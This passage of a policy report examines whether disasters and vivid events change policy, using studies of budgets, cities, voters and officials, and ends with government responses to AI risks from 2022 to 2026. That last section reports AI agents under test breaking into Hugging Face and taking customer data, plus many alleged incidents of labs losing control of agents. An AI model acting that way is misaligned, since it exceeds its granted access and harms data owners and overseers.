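Researchers also dispute the exact form of the pattern. Jones and colleagues described it as a power law, in which the share of changes larger than some size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If α is 2, changes of more than 20 per cent are a quarter as common as changes of more than 10 per cent. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers have often relied on such graphs to identify one. However, other distributions can look nearly straight over the range that budgets cover. Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper that advised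 caution about this practice. Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones worked on both the 2020 paper and the 2009 article. The caution weakens the claim to have found a general law, but not the simpler finding that budgets have many tiny changes and a few huge ones.

None of this shows that disasters cause the jumps. Breunig (2006) looked for political causes in four countries, examining among other things whether left-wing and right-wing governments make large changes differently. In one of his examples, an ordinary overall increase in spending concealed a cut of more than 20 per cent for energy and the environment and a rise of 13 per cent for foreign affairs and justice. Elections, wars, recessions and changes in accounting can all produce figures like these.

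To find out what disasters contribute, a researcher would have to date each jump and look for the reason officials gave at the time. The stated reason is needed because a jump can follow an event without being caused by it, as may have happened when NASA's asteroid budget jumped after the 2009 impact on Jupiter.

### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

In a 2021 study, Nohrstedt and colleagues found no general link between natural disasters and better policy. They used governments' reports to the United Nations on their progress under the Hyogo Framework, a plan for reducing losses from disasters that governments adopted in 2005. Governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, from early warning to public education. The researchers compared each country's average grade for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015.

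The researchers took their disaster data from an international database, which listed 10,976 events between 1970 and 2011. They used most of these events only to establish what was normal for each country. They then checked whether each country had more or worse disasters than usual in 2007–2011, and whether its grades rose afterwards.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement. But countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved slightly less, on average, than the others. The relationship was very weak and hardly depended on the kind of disaster or on national income. Chile's economic losses were more than five times their long-term average, and its grade rose by 0.85. Japan's losses, including those from the 2011 tsunami, were more than three times their average, and its grade did not change. Swaziland (now Eswatini), where disasters had affected fewer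 people than usual, improved the most, by 1.55.

This is good evidence that disasters do not routinely lead governments to prepare better. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the worst disasters, for several reasons.

The governments graded themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that no money depended on the grades, so officials had little reason to lie. But a disaster can change an honest official's standards. Someone who gave the country's flood warnings a 4 before a flood might give them a 3 afterwards, even if the government had improved them in the meantime. The researchers checked the grades of Swaziland and Chile, the two countries that reported the most progress, against published accounts. This could expose exaggerated progress but not reforms that the grades didn't reflect. Japan, for instance, set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, a change that could easily fail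 to show up on a general scale of disaster preparedness.

The periods were short and overlapped with the response. Suppose a country was hit in 2008, had raised its grade from 2 to 4 by its second report, in 2011, and then stayed at 4. The study would record a "before" average of 3 and an improvement of 1, although the real improvement was 2. If the country had skipped its first report, the study would record no improvement. The study was therefore most likely to miss fast reforms, which are the kind policy windows are supposed to produce.

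Averages can also hide the effects of rare, very large events. The database includes any natural disaster that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and few would count as focusing events. Suppose that 5 of the 85 countries suffered an exceptional disaster and that each raised its grade by a full point because of it. If all five were among 43 countries with worse disasters than usual, that group's average would rise by only 5/43, or 0.12. Grades varied so much between countries that a difference of about 0.1 between two groups of this size could easily arise by chance, so the comparison could have failed to detect five major reforms.

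Measuring each disaster against the country's own past has a similar drawback. Australia scored 2.94 on the index of deaths and Japan 3.27, although Australia's deadliest fires of the period killed 173 people and the Japanese earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000. A relative measure is sensible because people may react most to what is abnormal for them. But the events this study calls "severe" are often ones that few people outside the country would remember.

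### What cities did

Cities are closer to the damage than national governments, so one might expect them to respond more. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. It sorted the measures by whether they addressed the kind of disaster that had recently struck the region.

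| Kind of measure | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a recent kind of disaster | Flood defences after a flood | 1,691 | 47% |
| Against some other kind of disaster | Mapping the hottest districts in a city with no history of heat waves | 624 | 17% |
| General preparedness | Evacuation routes | 575 | 16% |
| Other | Monitoring wildlife | 714 | 20% |

The number and severity of disasters explained little of the difference between cities in the measures they reported. Large cities and cities in politically stable countries reported more measures of nearly every kind, regardless of the disasters they had experienced. Almost half of the measures did target a kind of disaster that had recently occurred, which might suggest that cities learn from experience.

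In politically stable countries, and in countries that scored highly for meritocracy, larger economic losses were associated with more measures against the same kind of disaster and more general preparedness. There was no such link in countries with low scores. Deaths and the number of people affected generally made no difference. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that expensive disasters mobilise powerful economic interests, while victims' groups may have less money and influence. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Wealth could also account for much of the result. Of the 229 cities in highly stable countries, 227 were in rich ones, which have more property to lose and more money to spend on protecting it.

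Cities that had suffered more disasters reported fewer measures against other hazards. In the simplest version of the analysis, each additional disaster was associated with about 0.23 fewer such measures, compared with an average of 1.1 per city. Dealing with one hazard may well leave officials no time to prepare for another, for example if their city floods every spring but also faces heat waves.

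Part of this result may come from how the measures are classified, though. Suppose a city has one plan each for floods, storms, drought, fire and heat. If its region has recently had only a flood, four of the plans count as preparation for other hazards. If a storm then strikes, only three do, although the city's plans haven't changed. This relabelling probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it should also increase the number of measures against recent disasters, and that increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for city size and national institutions.

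Cities acted more after recent disasters than after older ones, as one would expect if policy windows close. But the data do not include the date when a city first adopted each measure. Some of the flood defences that appear to respond to a flood in 2017 may have been under construction since 2010, just as Cleveland had already approved money to clean up the Cuyahoga before the fire of 1969. The sample was also limited to cities that chose to report their climate plans, and only 10 of the 549 were in low-income countries.

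### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in each county's vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. By following the same counties over time, they avoided confusing the effect of spending with lasting differences between places such as rural Kansas and Miami.

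Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was apparently the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year term, or $7.37 for each dollar. They assumed that the benefits continue in later terms but shrink as flood walls wear out. When they added up all the later terms, discounting future savings, they got about $15 for each dollar.

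The $15 figure has become popular, but it depends on those assumptions and on a regression that could be off by a wide margin. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021), a paper on coastal counties, reports that American studies of this type have found savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar spent. Even at the lowest figure, preparedness would save slightly more than it costs.

The government nevertheless spent far more on relief, and the gap grew.

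| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures are in 2008 prices and exclude grants to fire departments, which after 2001 were mostly related to terrorism. With those grants included, preparedness spending before the 2004 election was $3.55 per person, still a small fraction of relief spending.

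Healy and Malhotra also found that when a county suffered more damage, relief spending rose but preparedness spending did not change detectably. The theories of blocked learning predict this pattern, although relief did not visibly take money from preparedness. The data cover only federal spending, so they would not capture a reform such as a stricter national building standard.

The electoral reward for relief came entirely from direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Voters may simply like receiving money, so the results do not establish that they care about relief and not about prevention. Very little preparedness spending took the form of payments to individuals, and the estimate of its effect is too imprecise to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

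Voters may also fail to reward protective work such as a new culvert because it usually does not make the news. Refusals of disaster aid do, and Gasper and Reeves found that when a president refused a governor's request for aid after severe weather, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) most directly challenges the idea that voters are short-sighted. It reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Respondents still preferred prevention after reading ten arguments for putting relief first.

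They then described governors running for re-election who had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. The governors who spent more had paid for it with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with about 75 per cent of legislatures' referendums on all subjects. Eleven cases are too few to make that difference meaningful, but the result counts against the idea that voters dislike paying for prevention. Some of these votes followed a disaster, so they don't show that prevention is equally popular in years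 without one.

Both sets of results can be correct, because the survey told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas voters in real elections hear far more about relief than about prevention. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports that, in a survey experiment, the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise spending on prevention, so voters are less likely to learn of it and reward it.

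Gilens and colleagues also found little sign that living through a disaster increases people's support for prevention, and they cite an earlier national survey with a similar result. This conflicts with the expectation that disasters create public demand for safety. Most of the people surveyed already wanted prevention. Support for spending more on it fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as the COVID-19 pandemic receded, but the preference for prevention over relief remained strong.

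### How the famous reforms fit

The Exxon Valdez spill helped produce the Oil Pollution Act, but natural disasters in general do not seem to improve policy. These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a major safety reform in an ordinary year and a 10 per cent chance in a year that follows a major disaster, and that one year in twenty follows such a disaster. In 1,000 years of records from many countries, 50 years would follow a disaster. We would expect 5 reforms in those 50 years and 19 in the other 950.

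In this example, a disaster makes reform five times as likely, yet 45 of the 50 disasters lead to no reform, and 19 of the 24 reforms happen without a disaster. A historian could accurately document five disasters that changed the law, while a statistician with a few years of data and a rough measure of policy could easily find no effect.

The type of hazard probably also matters. The studies of countries and cities cover natural hazards, whereas most of the famous reforms concern industries. Tankers and reactors belong to a few companies that a regulator already has authority over, and engineers can often name the part or procedure that failed. Protecting a country from floods, by contrast, can require thousands of local decisions about where people may build. A weak average effect for floods and storms is therefore poor evidence of how governments respond to an industrial accident.

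The statistical studies also don't measure how much experience of a problem had accumulated before each disaster. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by Kristin O'Donovan that found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience accumulates, sometimes from neighbouring places. If that is right, as the threshold model also implies, an average over countries with and without such experience would hide the cases where a disaster did lead to reform.

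The city study comes closest to testing this, since it found that losses led to more action where institutions were stronger. But stable institutions are not the same as a prepared proposal, and their effect is hard to separate from that of wealth. Legislatures usually keep dated copies of their bills, including failed ones, so researchers could check whether a draft law already existed on the day of each disaster.

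## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence and vivid cases

Experiments can separate the effect of evidence from everything else happening at the time, which records of disasters and laws cannot do. Researchers randomly choose which officials see the evidence, then compare them with officials who did not. So far, these experiments suggest that officials are willing to learn from research but that their governments often fail to act on it. They also cast doubt on the common advice to win over politicians with a moving story.

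### Brazilian mayors and a cheap policy

In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors gathered in Brasília for a training convention. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues selected 1,818 who governed between 5,000 and 100,000 people. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite the other 937. At the session, an instructor showed the mayors a sample letter and told them that such letters had raised payment by about 12 per cent in trials elsewhere.

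Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32 per cent of the uninvited group used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points. The estimate for attendance has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect on those who attended could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points.

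Lack of information therefore seems to have partly held these mayors back. Re-election does not seem to have been the motive, since mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the mayors were persuaded by the research or simply learned that such letters exist, so a recommendation without evidence might have worked equally well. The researchers also chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless.

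### What American cities did with their own trials

The Brazilian mayors heard about research from other places, whereas DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied cities that had produced the evidence themselves. From 2015 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests small changes to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of letters and emails. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would get more people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the new wording raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

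These cities faced few of the usual obstacles to acting on evidence. Their staff had helped design the trials and had settled legal and political objections in advance, and the new messages cost little. Yet DellaVigna and colleagues, who contacted every department from March 2021 onwards, found that cities had adopted the new message after only 27 per cent of the trials. Forgetfulness was probably not the main reason, since their 2023 draft reports that staff correctly recalled the result in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered it.

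| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New message appeared to do harm | 25% |
| New message appeared to help, but the result could be chance | 25% |
| New message helped, and the result was statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| City's contact for the trial had since left | 19% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
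| City had not sent such a message before the trial | 12% |
| Trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had apparently done harm as one that had clearly helped, though the size of the effect may still have mattered. Each third of the trials contains about 24, so adoption rates of 17 and 38 per cent correspond to about four and nine adoptions. This gap could be chance, or it could reflect a real preference for messages that work.

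The contrast between old and new messages is much clearer. Researchers and staff at organisations like the Behavioural Insights Team had predicted a gap in adoption of 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55. It was just as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute the gap to organisational inertia. When a city already posts a letter every month, someone only has to change the wording, but when the letter existed only for the trial, someone has to take on the job of sending it, and in most cases nobody did. However, the cities did not choose at random which trials would use an existing letter, so departments may simply have cared more about subjects on which they already wrote to residents.

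As a result, the cities got only about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every message that worked. Such inertia may also have affected hazard policy. The EPA could reduce lead in petrol by changing a number in a rule that refiners already followed, whereas the asteroid survey that NASA's advisers proposed in 1992 needed a new network of telescopes. The two proposals also differed in cost and strength of evidence, so the comparison is only suggestive.

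### How officials weigh a study

Officials can also respond to evidence and still misjudge its value. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their predictions towards the result, but about a quarter did not change them.

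The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but probably not enough. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. Suppose an official gives the Jamaican study the same weight as her own earlier opinion. If the precision of a study depends only on its size, then under Bayes' rule she should give the Colombian study 10.9 times the weight of that opinion, or about 92 per cent of the total weight. The officials' answers imply a ratio of only 1.8, or 64 per cent. They may have trusted the large study too little, the small one too much, or both. If they also give too much weight to small samples of accidents, a single disaster could change their minds more than it should, but nobody tested this.

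Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for two errors in how people revise their beliefs. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. Only 21 per cent were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid officials and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented results that were better or worse than they had predicted, and then revised their probabilities.

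Respondents closed about 17 percentage points more of the gap between their old estimate and the new one when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. But many answers were hard to interpret because some respondents moved away from the new results or overshot them. Among those who did neither, the difference was only about 8 points and could be due to chance. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among the Brazilian officials.

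Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, although the evidence for this is weaker. In another part of the survey, they divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw less certain results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and more to research. This reaction is sensible, and it suggests that officials may be more careful about uncertainty when they spend money than when they estimate probabilities.

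Together, the two errors would raise the average estimate modestly and have a larger effect on confidence. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, someone who made both errors would expect a cash-transfer programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points instead of 4.1 after six typical studies, and the range they considered likely would be about a third too narrow. A bias towards good news would make officials quicker to accept a reassuring study of a hazard than an alarming one. But every experiment described so far concerned programmes that might do some good, and people may treat evidence of danger differently.

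### Stories and statistics

Experiments with officials themselves provide much less support for the influence of stories than Charles and Kendall's work, which found that statistics do not cancel out the influence of a causal story. Still, advocates often hear that politicians remember individual people better than statistics.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one such experiment, which used a real AI incident. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, or just a description of the think tank. Stories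 raised engagement, measured by clicks on links and interest in a webinar, by 30 per cent compared with the description alone. If 10 in every 100 legislators would have engaged after receiving the description, about 13 would have done so after receiving a story.

The expert information worked just as well as the stories. The 30 per cent figure also covers several stories, not only the one about the arrest. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI were more likely to respond, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. An email about a single AI incident might well attract less interest now that legislators hear about AI so often.

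The effect of a story may depend on who tells it. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, describes five trials at Penn State, each with about 6,000 to 11,000 emails to legislators about drug and alcohol use. Legislators clicked more often when the sender described a personal experience or motive. They opened and answered emails less often when the sender told someone else's story, and most reports of accidents are about someone other than the sender. In Canada's Northwest Territories, personal stories in invitations to a briefing did not raise attendance and may have lowered it, according to *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*. However, severe floods kept some officials away.

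Figures do not reliably get officials' attention either. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, researchers emailed American state legislators about behavioural health. Adding economic evidence or local data did not significantly change how many clicked the link to a policy brief or asked for a consultation, although the effects on other measures of engagement differed by party. Only 3.2 per cent of legislators clicked the link in the first email and 2.3 per cent in the second.

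In experiments, stories have been less effective at changing officials' opinions than at getting their attention. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages about public spending on childcare on 623 state legislators in late 2019. One group read about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two children. A second group read the same case for the policy without the couple, a third read both, and a fourth read nothing. The story did not increase support for the policy, and legislators who read it were slightly less willing to promote the policy than those who read nothing, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

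That drop is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and the results cover only about 8 per cent of the legislators invited. Liberal legislators already supported the policy almost as strongly as the scale allowed, so no message could have raised their support much. Yet the same story had increased support among the general public that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may read such stories sceptically because they themselves use stories to persuade people.

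*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* reports a larger difference. In the study, 331 local policymakers each read one of four briefs on using planning rules to reduce obesity. Of those who read the usual brief, 58.5 per cent agreed that it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who read a brief built around a story. These figures measure opinions of the briefs, and a council might have acted the same way after reading either one.

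These results count somewhat against the idea that a vivid example directly changes officials' minds. But a story about a couple looking for childcare is a much weaker stimulus than a burning oil rig. And since the story did persuade the public, a disaster might influence legislators mainly through their voters.

### What the experiments leave out

Tax reminders face no organised opposition, but hazard rules usually impose costs on companies that can pay for lawyers, studies and advertisements. The threat of industry opposition was enough to stop the planned American rules on cementing offshore wells, for example. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that political groups in favour of lighter AI regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. Officials in experiments typically hear one side, once, and no lobbyist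 contacts them afterwards. Evidence could have a much smaller effect in a real dispute, and these studies can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

A mayor can also order new letters without anyone else's vote, while a law needs a majority. Experiments on the public give a rough guide to how far evidence moves opinion. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, which combines many such experiments, found that evidence that a policy works typically raises public support from 50 to 54 per cent. Whether a change of that size affects policy depends on how close the decision already was. If evidence moved legislators by the same 4 points in a chamber of 100 members, a bill with 45 supporters would still fail, but one with 48 would pass.

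Focusing events are especially hard to study through experiments on individuals, because researchers need a comparison group that has not heard of the event, and everyone hears of it at about the same time. Much of a focusing event's force may come from this shared awareness. A legislator who reads about an accident in a private email knows that her rivals, her voters and the local newspaper have probably not seen it. After a real disaster, she knows that they have heard about it and expect her to say something. A private email also cannot set off an availability cascade, in which people become more alarmed because others are.

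Researchers could get closer to real decisions than most of these studies do. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing roughly 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly picked four for each legislator. Researchers could use the same method for a safety bill by giving some legislators an account of an accident and others statistics on the same hazard, then recording who sponsored the bill after the industry had made its case.

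DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt messages that had worked in the city trials. The employees ranked priority from their leaders above money, staff and training, and put stronger evidence among the least useful. Their answers suggest that a disaster, unlike research, might lead officials to prioritize a neglected proposal, even if it adds nothing to the evidence.

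## What governments did after AI incidents and warnings, 2022 to 2026

Between late 2022 and the end of 2026, governments had several reasons to consider the dangers of AI: events such as the release of ChatGPT and a break-in by AI agents, evidence from tests of what new models could do, and public warnings in September 2026 from people who build AI that it might kill everyone. American politicians responded each time with proposals, sometimes within days. By early December 2026, however, Congress had passed none of the main ones. The binding safety rules for AI developers in the United States came from state laws that legislators had begun writing before the break-in.

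### ChatGPT and a duty that lasted a year

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time. But it did no obvious harm, so whether it counts as a focusing event depends on how much future danger one thinks it revealed.

Italy acted first, under an existing law. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and similar systems that April. The rules were in force by August 15, eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared.

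In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution he had asked ChatGPT to write, urging Congress to focus on AI. The White House then sought voluntary safety commitments from the industry. Seven leading companies made them in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to a White House statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

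President Biden went further in an executive order that October, which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The Commerce Department began using this power about three months later, some 14 months after ChatGPT's release. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026), so the requirement lasted only about a year.

In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group issued a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards around it. There was little follow-up, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

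International attention also shifted away from safety. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed in Britain in 2023, focused heavily on AI safety. MeriTalk contrasts it with the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The United States had changed presidents in between, and the new wording matched the new administration's views. That is a simpler explanation for the shift than pressure fading with time, as in the threshold model.

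### Mythos Preview and testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had increased sharply. Only selected organisations received the model, so that they could secure their own software. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

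Like the 1974 research on CFCs, this evidence of danger came before anyone had measured any damage. The federal government responded quickly. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks.

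The order also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software vulnerabilities. Anthropic was already doing something similar with Mythos Preview, so the model probably influenced the order. But the idea of government testing predates Mythos Preview, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the same Commerce Department centre, under an earlier name, test their models.

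The vetting is voluntary for companies. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology (Newsday, 2026). The administration also kept the details confidential. On September 9, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the details, outsiders cannot tell what would make a model fail or what would happen if it did.

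### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The break-in fits the definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release does, since it was sudden, did some harm and suggested that much worse was possible. It fits the criterion of public visibility less well because, unlike oil on a beach, an accident inside an AI laboratory becomes public mainly when a company discloses it. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, outsiders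 were unaware of most of these near misses, as they were of the one at the Davis-Besse reactor in 1977.

#### A bill within two days

On July 23 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the terms:

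- The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days.
- The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for a company that ignored an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the break-in, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran may have written much of the text before they heard about the Hugging Face break-in, which would explain why the bill appeared so quickly and why it fits the incident poorly. The USA Patriot Act, for comparison, was largely a collection of older proposals.

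Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before its session ended in January 2027. In late November it was still in committee.

#### OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI changed its practices faster than any government changed its rules. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported that month. It paused work again from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

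OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These precautions are more specific than any in the White House accord that followed in September. But they apply only to OpenAI, which can relax them when a competitor gets ahead. AI companies share the interest that led American nuclear operators to inspect one another's plants after Three Mile Island, but OpenAI's rules give competitors no right to inspect its work.

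#### California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, fifty days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in did not prompt them, though it may have made them easier to sign. OpenAI supported the bills, and a software trade association opposed them.

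Newsom's next step is better evidence that the incidents mattered. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, arguing that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering how people would use it. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of that bill, including a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that he was responding to alarm over rogue AI incidents. This is a good example of an old proposal getting a second chance, though AI had also become much more capable since the veto, so the incidents may not be the whole reason.

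California then sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed the suit on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Bonta alleges that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices.

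The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices and obey orders to change them, and those orders could matter much more than the fines.

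OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified and pointed to the reports it had published since July. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, notes that Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over alleged harm to consumers. Florida's suit came before the break-in and concerned a different danger from Bonta's.

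### The September warnings

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had given up his shares in the company. Several current employees, including the researcher Evan Hubinger, agreed with him.

Coxon's posts repeated an existing warning and contained no new measurements. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. The posts added evidence of sincerity, because an employee who gives up shares to warn of extinction loses money by doing so, while a chief executive who gives the same warning may be advertising how powerful the product is.

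Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the response in Congress as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with comments from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Dozens of members called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

The break-in may explain some of the difference. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) presented Coxon's warning alongside the "Hugging Face hack" of a few weeks before. The warning may also have drawn attention to the break-in. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the break-in in the same week as Coxon's post, seven weeks after OpenAI had announced it. In the threshold model, the warning and the break-in would each have added to the pressure from the other, but the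 coming election could have had the same effect.

Lawmakers' proposals varied widely:

- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill on September 23 to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
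- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee.
- Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July, well before Coxon's post, that work on it had already been going on for some time.

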